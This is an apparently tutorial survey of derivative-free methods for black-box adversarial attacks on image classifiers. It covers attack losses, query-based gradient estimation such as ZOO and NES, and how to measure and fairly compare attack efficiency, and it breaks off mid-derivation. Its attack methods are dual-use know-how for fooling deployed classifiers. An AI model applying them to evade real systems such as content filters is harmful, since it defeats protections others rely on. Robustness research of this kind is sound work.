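# Derivative-free optimisation methods for attacking neural networks: random finite differences, stochastic three-point search and trust-region methods compared

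## Attacking a classifier through its outputs alone

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are images. A neural network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, and a change too faint for a person to notice can move the highest score from the right class to a wrong one. Clément Royer's *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (2026) gives the example of a hog that a widely used network labels an airliner with high confidence. Researchers have found the same weakness in spam filters, speech recognition and language processing.

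Anyone who has the network's weights can look for such a change using backpropagation. This procedure, which computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, and the attacker uses it to adjust the pixels. Many attackers and testers lack the weights and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. They can instead use derivative-free optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values. Its classical methods suit problems with few variables, but even a small colour image has thousands.

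### The attack as a minimisation problem

Write the image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The number $n$ is the dimension of the problem. The network returns a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

$$\min_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon,\quad x+d\in[0,1]^n .$$

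The loss $L$ measures how far the attack is from success. The first constraint limits the size of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$, the largest change that the rules of the test allow, and the second keeps the altered image a valid image. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, $\|d\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ lets every value change by up to 5% of its range. In the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|d\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an attacker may concentrate most of that change in a few pixels.

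The two norms lead to different searches. An $\ell_\infty$ bound is a box that limits each pixel value separately, so an attacker who oversteps can clip each value back on its own. An $\ell_2$ bound limits the sum of squared changes over the whole image, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Values of $\varepsilon$ also do not carry over from one norm to the other. On a 32 by 32 colour image, moving every value by 0.05 gives a change of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.05 but $\ell_2$ length $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$.

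Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such bounds do not match real attacks very well. Someone disguising malware, for example, needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. They still defend studying the bounded problem, because it is precise enough to test and because a network that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

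Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes an error. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used attack that repaints random squares of the image, leaves most of these attacks out of its comparisons because they need far more queries. A query is one evaluation of the attacked network on one input, and the number of queries measures how much work a search takes.

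### Two losses, worked through

The predicted label makes a poor loss. It stays constant until the moment it flips, so a searcher learns nothing from it on the way. The usual replacement is the margin loss, the gap between two scores. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label $t$. With $y$ the correct class, the margin losses are

$$L_{\text{untargeted}} = f_y-\max_{k\neq y} f_k,\qquad L_{\text{targeted}}=\max_{k\neq t} f_k-f_t ,$$

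and in both cases the attack has succeeded once the loss drops below zero.

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For a class $k$ it equals

$$\mathrm{CE}_k=-f_k+\log\sum_j e^{f_j}=-\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class (the softmax formula). A targeted attack minimises $\mathrm{CE}_t$. An untargeted attack wants the correct class to become improbable, so it maximises $\mathrm{CE}_y$, or minimises $-\mathrm{CE}_y$, which comes to the same thing.

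Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a picture of a cat. The numbers are invented.

| | Original image | After a change $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (cat, dog, ship) | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 1.2, 1.4, −0.5 |
| Probabilities | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.416, 0.508, 0.076 |
| Untargeted margin loss | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy loss, $-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{cat}}$ | −0.349 | −0.877 |
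| Targeted margin loss, target ship | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Targeted cross-entropy loss, target ship | 3.349 | 2.577 |

After the change, the network's predicted label is "dog". The untargeted attack has succeeded, and its margin loss is now negative. The attack targeting "ship" is still some way from succeeding, although both of its losses have fallen. Cross-entropy does not cross zero when an attack succeeds, so an attacker who uses it has to check the predicted label separately.

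An attacker who receives probabilities instead of raw scores can still compute the margin. The sum in the softmax formula is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one logarithm from another. For example, $\log 0.705-\log 0.259$ is 1.0, which is also the difference between the raw scores 2.0 and 1.0. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this form in *ZOO*, an early finite-difference attack, and called the logarithm essential. A well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the logarithm reduces that dominance without changing the order of the classes.

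Which loss works better depends on the attack's goal. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the margin for untargeted attacks but found that it used queries inefficiently in targeted ones, especially on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They guessed that this happens because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing between steps, so successive changes to the image partly cancel. For targeted attacks they switched to cross-entropy, which involves every class at once. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, used a loss between the two, $\log\sum_{i\neq t}f_i-\log f_t$. If the $f_i$ are probabilities, this loss crosses zero only when the target has half of the total, which is more than a targeted attack needs. Two search methods that minimise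 different losses are therefore not solving quite the same problem.

### Gradients, scores or labels

Security researchers classify attackers by what they can access. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Each query returns the scores or probabilities of the classes in a score-based attack, but only the predicted label in a label-only attack, also called decision-based. Chen and colleagues add a "no-box" attacker, who cannot query the target at all and must build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer to the target.

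Commercial services have differed in how much information they return. In the examples listed by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, a detector of indecent images returned a full probability, Google's Cloud Vision service returned confidence scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos attached labels without scores.

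They also measured how query counts and success rates change when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with perturbations bounded by 0.05 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. When the attacker saw all the class probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and success fell to 93.6%. With only the top label, the median was 2.7 million queries and 90% succeeded, though this setting was tested on 100 images and the other two on 1,000. Each setting used a different algorithm, so the differences reflect both the information available and the quality of the attack. Still, it is hard to explain by algorithm design alone why label-only attacks took more than 200 times as many queries as attacks that used all the probabilities.

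A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network on the target's answers and attack the substitute with gradients. Royer describes this as efficient for generating many adversarial examples, since the same substitute serves for all of them. However, examples that fool the substitute may not transfer to the target, particularly in a targeted attack. Searching directly on the target's own scores avoids this problem.

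### Why testers work from scores

One reason to attack a classifier through its outputs alone is that the weights of most deployed systems are unpublished. An outside tester has the same access as any customer.

The other reason to attack through outputs alone applies even when the tester has the weights. Some defences corrupt the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this. The defence may include a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, so that the gradient is missing or wrong. It may randomise the network or the input, which also randomises the gradient. Or it may run the network several times, feeding each output back in as the next input, so that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Seven of the defences from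 ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

Testers can use a score-based attack to check a gradient-based one. A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more, so if the black-box attack finds errors that the gradient-based one misses, something is wrong with the gradient or with how the tester used it. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) applies this reasoning to a new defence. AutoAttack, a standard battery that combines several gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, left the network about as accurate as a strong gradient-based attack did on its own, and the paper counts this as evidence against gradient masking. Testers also use score-based attacks on unfamiliar designs. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), for example, includes Square Attack, with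 the untargeted margin loss, in its tests of one such architecture.

Passing checks of this kind is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined defences that inject random noise into the network. Researchers had come to treat five warning signs of masking as a sufficient test, but Popovic and colleagues argue that some cases of masking do not fit them. A score-based test also cannot replace a white-box one because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not vice versa.

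Some score-based attacks work better than others against gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that masking also harms attacks that approximate the gradient by finite differences. Such an attack uses tiny changes in score around the current image to estimate the gradient, which the defence has corrupted. An attack that only compares the losses at two well-separated points does not need the local slope to be meaningful. For a tester who suspects masking, the choice of search method therefore affects more than the number of queries.

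### Thousands of variables

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from scores is to change one input value by a small amount $h$, query the network, subtract the old loss from the new one and divide by $h$. This gives one component of the gradient. Estimating all $n$ components takes $n+1$ queries, or $2n$ if the attacker shifts each value both up and down for better accuracy.

For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, $n$ is 784. For CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in three channels, it is 3,072. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 images, so $n$ is 268,203, and Chen and colleagues calculate that one two-sided gradient estimate requires 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that a commercial image service charges 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries.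 At that rate a single gradient estimate would cost nearly 1,300 dollars, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. Even on CIFAR-10, Royer budgets 30,720 queries for ten steps of projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack, which steps along the gradient and then moves the image back inside the bound.

Classical derivative-free solvers also struggle with high-dimensional inputs. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that COBYLA accepted at most $2^{16}$ (65,536) variables in a popular Python library, fewer than an ImageNet image has. Royer puts the usual range of BOBYQA, a solver that fits quadratic models, at up to a few hundred variables. A full quadratic in $n$ variables has $1+n+n(n+1)/2$ coefficients. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 4,723,201, and determining them all by interpolation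 would take as many queries.

An attack can succeed without anything close to a complete gradient or a complete model. Chen and colleagues observe that one well-known white-box attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, and that rough estimates were enough for very high success rates in their experiments. An attacker can therefore search along a few random directions at each step and accept a cruder step. However, Liu and colleagues note that methods of this type typically converge more slowly in proportion to the dimension $n$.

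### Four families of method

Royer sorts derivative-free methods into four families. Finite-difference methods, often called zeroth-order methods, estimate the gradient from differences in the loss and then take an ordinary gradient step. Direct search methods try points in chosen directions and move to one with a lower loss, without estimating the gradient. Model-based methods fit a linear or quadratic function to the losses already measured and minimise it to decide where to query next. Population-based methods, such as genetic algorithms, maintain a set of candidate images and generate new ones from the best of them.

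Random finite differences belong to the first family, but use a few random directions instead of all $n$ coordinates. Stochastic three-point search is direct search in its simplest form. It draws one random direction, tries a step forward and a step back, and keeps the best of those two points and the current one. Trust-region methods are model-based. They rely on the model only within a certain radius of the current point, which gives them their name. To make the model practical for images, an attacker can confine each step to a random subspace spanned by $p$ directions, with $p$ far below $n$. Square Attack is also a direct search, but its moves are designed for images and the networks that process them.

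Ilyas and colleagues show that their gradient estimator amounts to finite differences along random Gaussian directions, although they took it from "natural evolution strategies", a name that suggests a population method. The first two families are also similar. A two-sided finite difference along a random direction $u$ queries the network at $x+hu$ and $x-hu$, and three-point search with the same step size would query the same two images. The finite-difference method divides the difference between the two losses by $2h$ and uses the result as a slope, which sets the length of its next move, whereas three-point search uses only the order of the losses.

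## How the efficiency of an attack is measured

An attack is run on a set of images with a limit on the number of queries per image, called the query budget. The result for each image is either the number of queries used when the network first made the required error, or a failure if the budget ran out first. Every common measure of efficiency summarises these results as a number or a curve. Different measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, mainly because they treat failures differently.

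The success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds within the budget. Images that the network already misclassifies should not count, because an attack succeeds on them without changing anything. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks through shared code and left such images out of the success rate. They also report the mean and median number of queries, computed over successful attacks only. Attack papers often do the same, since there is no query count at which a failed attack succeeded. However, failing on the hard images can then lower an attack's average query count.

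### Two attacks on 100 images

In an invented example, two attacks each get a budget of 5,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images, with a mean of 500 queries. Attack B succeeds on the same 60 with a mean of 450, and on 30 more with a mean of 2,400.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean queries over successes | 500 | 1,100 |
| Mean queries on the 60 images that both attacks break | 500 | 450 |
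| Mean over all 100 images, failures charged 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,490 |
| All queries spent, per success | 3,833 | 1,656 |

B's mean over successes is $(60\times 450+30\times 2{,}400)/90=1{,}100$, more than twice A's, even though B needs fewer queries on average for the 60 images that both attacks break. A's mean is lower only because it excludes the 30 images that B breaks and A cannot.

Counting the full query budget for each failure removes this effect. A's total is then $60\times 500+40\times 5{,}000=230{,}000$ queries, or 2,300 per image, and B's is 149,000, or 1,490 per image. Dividing the same totals by the number of successes gives the average number of queries per adversarial example, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who pays by the query.

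The charged mean depends on the budget, so it is only meaningful when the budget is reported with it. If the tester doubled the budget to 10,000 queries and neither attack broke any more images, A's charged mean would rise to 4,300 and B's to 1,990. The charged mean also understates the difficulty of the failures, because it counts each one as the original budget of 5,000 queries when success would have taken more, if it was possible at all.

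A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very long attacks. A tester can take it over all the images by ranking every failure as slower than every success, which gives a well-defined median for any attack that succeeds more than half the time. However, the median ignores how an attack does on the harder half of the images. If B's extra 30 successes are all slower than its first 60, both medians come from the 60 images that both attacks break, and they do not reflect B's main advantage.

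Combining the success rate and the mean into one ratio does not necessarily help. Zheng and colleagues judge how hard different networks are to attack by dividing the mean number of queries over successful attacks by the success rate. This ratio is $500/0.6\approx 833$ for A and $1{,}100/0.9\approx 1{,}222$ for B, so A would still look better. They don't use the ratio to rank attacks, but the same distortion could arise when comparing networks. If an attack succeeds only on the easy images for one network and on nearly all images for another, the first network might appear easier to attack.

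### Success curves

A success curve avoids the choice of a single number. If $T_i$ is the number of queries the attack needs on image $i$, with $T_i=\infty$ for a failure, and there are $N$ images, the curve is

$$S(q)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i: T_i\le q\,\}\big| .$$

The height of the curve at $q$ is the success rate that the attack would have had with a budget of $q$ queries. A reader limited to 1,000 queries needs only the height at $q = 1{,}000$. If one attack's curve is above another's at every point, that attack has the higher success rate at every budget. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on the budget, which a single average cannot show.

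The curve also contains the charged mean. For a budget $Q$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min(T_i,Q)=\int_0^Q \big(1-S(q)\big)\,dq ,$$

which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. In the example this area is 2,300 for A and 1,490 for B.

Ughi and colleagues compare five attacks in this way, with budgets of 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. They test every attack with the same networks, images and perturbation bounds.

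### Perturbation size and running time

Some experiments measure the size of the change to the image instead of the number of successes. This suits attacks that start from an image the network already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, as many label-only attacks do. Such an attack has an adversarial example from the start, so its success rate is always 100% and doesn't measure its efficiency. Zheng and colleagues therefore plot the mean squared difference from the original image against the number of queries.

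In the bounded problem, the size of the perturbation matters much less. An attack may change every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, and one that needs only half of $\varepsilon$ is not scored higher. The choice of measure can also favour one family of methods. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, reports that gradient-estimating attacks do better at making the perturbation small, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better within a fixed bound, particularly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

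Running time matters when the attacker can query the model freely. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave. The attacker can query it without limit but cannot read its weights, so local computation becomes the main limit on the attack.

Two label-only attacks on Inception-v3 ranked differently when compared by number of queries and by running time. The first uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the queries so far and uses it to choose the next one. The second, RayS, is a random search with very little computation between queries. The Bayesian attack had the higher success rate at equal numbers of queries, up to its limit of 1,000. At equal running times RayS was well ahead, because the Bayesian attack works with a matrix that grows with every query. When the attacker could see all the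 class scores, Square Attack beat a Bayesian attack on both measures. Trust-region methods also fit a model between queries, so a comparison that counts only queries leaves out the time this takes.

### Data profiles and performance profiles

Derivative-free optimisation has its own standard tools for comparing solvers. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, proposed data profiles for comparisons in which the number of function evaluations is limited, and used them alongside the older performance profile.

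Both profiles need a rule for when a solver has solved a problem. An attack has a natural one, since the label either changes or does not. A general minimisation problem has no such event, and the true minimum is often unknown. Moré and Wild's test compares each solver with the best result that any of them achieved. A solver passes at the first point $x$ where

$$f(x)\le f_L+\tau\,\big(f(x_0)-f_L\big).$$

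$x_0$ is the starting point, $f_L$ is the lowest value any compared solver found within the budget, and $\tau$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With $\tau=0.1$, a solver must achieve 90% of the best known decrease. If the loss starts at 3 and the best solver reaches −1, the best decrease is 4, and another solver passes once it reduces the loss to −0.6.

Write $t_{p,s}$ for the number of evaluations that solver $s$ needs to pass the test on problem $p$, with $t_{p,s}=\infty$ if it never does. With $P$ the set of problems and $n_p$ the dimension of problem $p$, the data profile of solver $s$ is

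$$d_s(\alpha)=\frac{1}{|P|}\,\Big|\Big\{\,p\in P:\ \frac{t_{p,s}}{n_p+1}\le\alpha\Big\}\Big| .$$

The divisor $n_p+1$ is the number of evaluations in one full one-sided finite-difference gradient, so $\alpha$ measures the number of evaluations in units of gradient estimates. This allows problems of different sizes to be compared on one axis. In an attack experiment all the images usually have the same size, so the division only rescales the axis. If the tester also replaces the accuracy test with misclassification, the data profile becomes a success curve.

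The scaling also shows how small attack budgets are by the standards of classical optimisation. For a CIFAR-10 image, 5,000 queries are enough for about 1.6 gradient estimates, and for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, 10,000 queries are enough for less than 0.07 of one.

A performance profile compares each solver with the fastest one on the same problem. The ratio

$$r_{p,s}=\frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}$$

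is 1 for the fastest solver, 2 for one that needs twice as many evaluations, and infinite for one that fails. The profile $\rho_s(\alpha)$ is the share of problems on which $r_{p,s}\le\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ it gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and for large $\alpha$ it levels off at the share it solved at all. Suppose that, in the earlier example, A took exactly 500 queries and B exactly 450 on each of the 60 images that both attacks break. B's profile would then start at 90%. A's would start at zero, jump to 60% at a ratio of 1.11 and stay there. Neither profile would show whether the typical attack took 50 queries or 50,000, because the ratios remove the absolute cost.

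The results of both tools depend on which solvers are compared. A new solver that finds a lower $f_L$ makes the accuracy test stricter for all the others, and a new fastest solver raises their ratios, even though their runs have not changed. *Benchmarking DFO*, a set of course slides from the Montreal research centre GERAD, presents the profiles for unconstrained problems, deterministic algorithms and no parallel evaluation, whereas attacks have a perturbation bound, often choose their directions at random and usually query the network in batches. A tester can handle the randomness by treating each pair of image and random seed as a separate problem.

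Optimisation researchers still use these profiles. Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026) include both in OptiProfiler, a platform for benchmarking derivative-free solvers. Moré and Wild's original comparison covered smooth, noisy and piecewise-smooth problems, and the one model-based solver they tested did better than the other two. That is a reason to try model-based methods on attacks, but their test measured the decrease in a function's value, so it is not evidence about success rates.

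### Why a lower loss may not mean more successes

Optimisation papers often report the loss that each method reaches after a fixed number of evaluations. This can be misleading for an attack. Suppose ten images each start with a margin loss of 1. One method lowers every loss to 0.1, but the network still classifies all ten images correctly. Another lowers five of the losses to −0.1 and leaves the rest at 1. Its average loss is 0.45, much worse than the first method's, but it has produced five adversarial examples.

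The mean loss can also improve after an attack has succeeded. Lowering an image's loss from −0.1 to −2 reduces the mean considerably without causing another misclassification. A method that continues after success will therefore look better on this measure than one that stops, as it should, at the first error.

Even on a single image, cross-entropy can rank a failed attack above a successful one. In a targeted attack, suppose the target class has probability 0.40 and the correct class 0.45. The attack has failed, with a loss of $-\log 0.40\approx 0.92$. If the target instead has probability 0.30 and no other class exceeds 0.25, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is higher, at about 1.20. The margin loss avoids this error because its sign always matches the outcome, though averaging it over images still causes the problem described above.

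Moré and Wild's accuracy test has the same limitation when $f$ is an attack loss. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and the best of several methods reduces it to 0.5. With $\tau=0.1$, any method that reaches 0.75 counts as having solved the problem, although no method has fooled the network.

Suya and colleagues ran a transfer attack, which uses substitute networks, against a target trained to resist attacks. The success rate peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the substitutes kept improving until the end of the run. A score-based attack measures its loss on the target itself, so its loss and success rate should not diverge in quite this way.

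The loss can still show whether a failed attack was close to succeeding or had stalled, and it can distinguish between methods when the budget is too small for any of them to succeed. Ughi and colleagues plot the loss for a single image to illustrate one design choice in their own attack, but they rank the five attacks by success.

### What else must be equal

Query counts can be used to compare two search methods only if the rest of the experiment is the same, including the loss. Switching between the margin loss and cross-entropy can change query counts even when the search method stays the same.

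The perturbation bound strongly affects success rates. In Zheng and colleagues' untargeted tests of score-based attacks, every attack succeeded at most 31% of the time when each pixel value could change by 1/255, and at least 79% of the time at 32/255. In Ughi and colleagues' tests, which of the five attacks performed best also depended on the bound, as well as on whether the network had been trained to resist adversarial examples.

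An attack's starting point can account for many of its successes. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images after a single query, using only its initial random pattern and no feedback from the network. A method that starts from the unaltered image cannot match this, however good its search is, so a fair test of search methods gives them all the same starting image.

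Stopping rules differ in less obvious ways. A finite-difference attack may query 50 nearby images to estimate one gradient. If one of them is already misclassified and satisfies the bound, the attacker could stop there and use it. An implementation that checks the label only after each gradient step will miss that image and report a higher query count.

Query counts rarely include the queries used for tuning, such as those used to try ten step sizes on a hundred images. Someone proposing a new attack also has more reason to tune it than to tune competing attacks. Using each attack's published settings, as Ughi and colleagues do, prevents deliberate neglect of the competing attacks, but it still favours attacks whose settings were published for networks and perturbation bounds similar to those in the comparison.

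Measured efficiency depends partly on chance, both in the choice of images and in the search itself. With 100 images, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences mean little. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and found that success rates and mean query counts changed little between sets, although results for individual images varied widely. Repeated runs on the same image need a consistent rule for counting successes. A tester who counts an image as broken when any one of five runs succeeds has given the attack five times the query budget of a single run.

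A comparison of attacks has to count evaluations consistently. A graphics processor can evaluate 50 images at once in little more time than it takes for one, but the batch still counts as 50 queries. Reusing a stored value adds no queries. If three-point search stores the loss of the current image, each step takes two queries, and a budget of 5,000 allows about 2,500 steps. Evaluating the current image again at each step raises this to three queries and reduces the number of steps to about 1,670.

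### Pitfalls in published comparisons

Suya and colleagues mainly object that papers often compare attackers who have different information. Their example is ODS-RGF, a finite-difference attack whose search directions are computed from the gradients of substitute networks. Its original paper compared it with Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for Square Attack, although its success rate was slightly lower (97.7% against 100%).

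Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four substitute networks. They first created adversarial examples on the substitutes and tried them on the target, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which this failed. The success rate stayed at 100% and the mean number of queries fell to 117. Most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage had come from the substitutes, and a simple way of using them worked better.

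An attack that uses less information can be the stronger baseline. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack for the targeted setting in which the network returns only its top class and that class's confidence. Their version clearly beat the best existing method for this setting, but SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the confidence score, did better at most query counts. Without SignFlip in the comparison, the new attack would have looked like the best available.

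They also object to comparing attacks after equal numbers of iterations. In their tests of transfer attacks, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but MIDI-FGSM was ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images, because it ran almost twice as fast. Counting iterations can also mislead when comparing query-based methods, because one iteration of three-point search takes two or three queries, while one iteration of finite differences may take 50 or more.

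Nearly every attack succeeds when any wrong label will do, the bound on the perturbation is loose and the network has no defence, so such tests show little difference between attacks. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with targeted attacks, tighter bounds and networks trained to resist attacks. Against one such network, the success rates of the best and worst transfer attacks they tested differed by about 30 percentage points.

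### BlackboxBench's protocol

*BlackboxBench* fixes many of these choices in advance. Its code divides every query-based attack into four parts: choosing the starting image, querying the network, generating a perturbation and checking whether to accept it. Zheng and colleagues can therefore replace the part that distinguishes an attack and keep the rest of the code the same.

Zheng and colleagues use the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The perturbation is bounded by 0.03 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 3 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Untargeted attacks get 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks get 100,000, because most of them would not produce a single adversarial example with only 10,000. The target is the class with the median score on the original image, which avoids both the easiest and the hardest choice. Tuning settings come from the original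 papers where these exist. Otherwise, Zheng and colleagues search for reasonable values for each dataset and network, then keep them fixed across types of attack.

The protocol leaves some differences between attacks uncontrolled. Zheng and colleagues run most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, which may do badly in the other for reasons unrelated to their search method. The score-based group also mixes attacks that use substitute networks with attacks that do not. Those with substitutes rank highest, so the overall ranking partly reflects their extra information. In the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, almost every score-based attack reaches a high success rate by the end of the budget, so it is more useful to compare how quickly the curves rise.

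## Random finite differences and the choice of directions

A finite-difference attack with random directions combines the slopes of the loss along a few of them into a rough gradient. Write $F(x)=L(f(x))$ for the loss as a function of the image. With $p$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_p$ of length 1 and a small distance $h$, the two usual estimators of the gradient are

$$\hat g_{\text{forward}}=\frac{n}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{F(x+hu_i)-F(x)}{h}\,u_i,\qquad \hat g_{\text{central}}=\frac{n}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{F(x+hu_i)-F(x-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i .$$

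The forward estimator compares each shifted image with the current one, and the central estimator compares two images shifted in opposite directions. Each term is an estimated slope multiplied by its direction. For a random unit direction, this product averages $1/n$ of the gradient, so the attacker multiplies by $n$ to restore the gradient's length.

Some attacks use Gaussian directions, whose $n$ entries are independent standard normal numbers. Such a direction has a length close to $\sqrt n$, so the factor $n$ is unnecessary. The same $h$ also moves the image about $\sqrt n$ times as far as it would along a unit direction, so published values of $h$ are not directly comparable. For example, $h=0.001$ shifts a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 along a unit direction and by about 0.055 along a Gaussian one.

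Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, Ilyas and colleagues combine the estimate with a projected step,

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ clips the pixel values back to the permitted range. The sign discards the size of each component, so the factor $n/p$ has no effect on this update. Under an $\ell_2$ bound the attacker can step along the estimate itself and shorten the total change whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon$.

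With $p$ directions, a forward step takes $p+1$ queries and a central step takes $2p$. For 50 directions, 5,000 queries allow 98 forward steps or 50 central ones. Fifty directions give a very crude estimate of the gradient's 3,072 components. If all the components had the same size, the estimate would have the right sign for only about 55% of them. The step still tends to lower the loss, because slightly more pixels move the right way than the wrong way and their effects add up.

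### From single pixels to random directions

ZOO, the finite-difference attack of 2017, uses individual pixel values as its directions. At each step it picks 128 of them at random, estimates the slope for each by a central difference with $h=0.0001$, and changes only those 128 values. Each step takes 256 queries. On ImageNet, ZOO searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the 299 by 299 pixels of the Inception-v3 input, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images it raises the resolution during the search and samples more often from regions that have already changed a lot.

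In its original tests, ZOO succeeded in all untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in 98.9% of targeted attacks on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. On 150 ImageNet images, 88.9% of untargeted attacks succeeded within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. The hardest test was to make the network label a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual increase in resolution, it had not succeeded after 20,000 steps, and without the selective sampling it needed 17,403.

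*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) replaced the pixel-by-pixel differences with natural evolution strategies. This method starts from the average loss over a cloud of images around the current one, $J(x)=\mathbb E[F(x+hu)]$ with $u$ Gaussian. Written as an integral, the average is $\int F(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$, where $\pi$ is the density of the cloud. Moving $x$ shifts the density but leaves $F(\theta)$ alone, so only the density needs differentiating. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and $\nabla_x\log\pi=u/h$ for a Gaussian cloud, the result is

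$$\nabla J(x)=\frac1h\,\mathbb E\big[F(x+hu)\,u\big].$$

An attacker can approximate this average by sampling. Pairing each $u$ with $-u$ gives the central estimator for Gaussian directions. The derivation does not require a differentiable loss, so it also applies to a loss with kinks, although the attacker then follows the gradient of the smoothed loss $J$.

*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* claims far fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel differences need. It saves queries by accepting a rough estimate of the whole gradient. Ilyas and colleagues later reported a median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, far below ZOO's 3.9 million, but the two figures come from different problems. ZOO's figure is for the bagel image, a deliberately hard case, and ZOO minimises the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation together with the attack loss, whereas Ilyas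 and colleagues only had to stay within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ bound.

AutoZOOM, a 2018 successor to ZOO, combines random directions with a smaller search space. It enlarges a compact perturbation to full image size either by ordinary resizing or with the decoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

### How far apart to query

The distance $h$ has to balance two errors. If $h$ is large, the loss may curve between the two images, so the difference may no longer give the slope at the current one. If $h$ is small, the change in loss is also small, and a slight inaccuracy in the scores can swamp it.

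Suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and each measured loss $\tilde F$ is wrong by at most $s$. For one forward difference along a unit direction,

$$\left|\frac{\tilde F(x+hu)-\tilde F(x)}{h}-\nabla F(x)\cdot u\right|\;\le\;\frac{Mh}{2}+\frac{2s}{h}.$$

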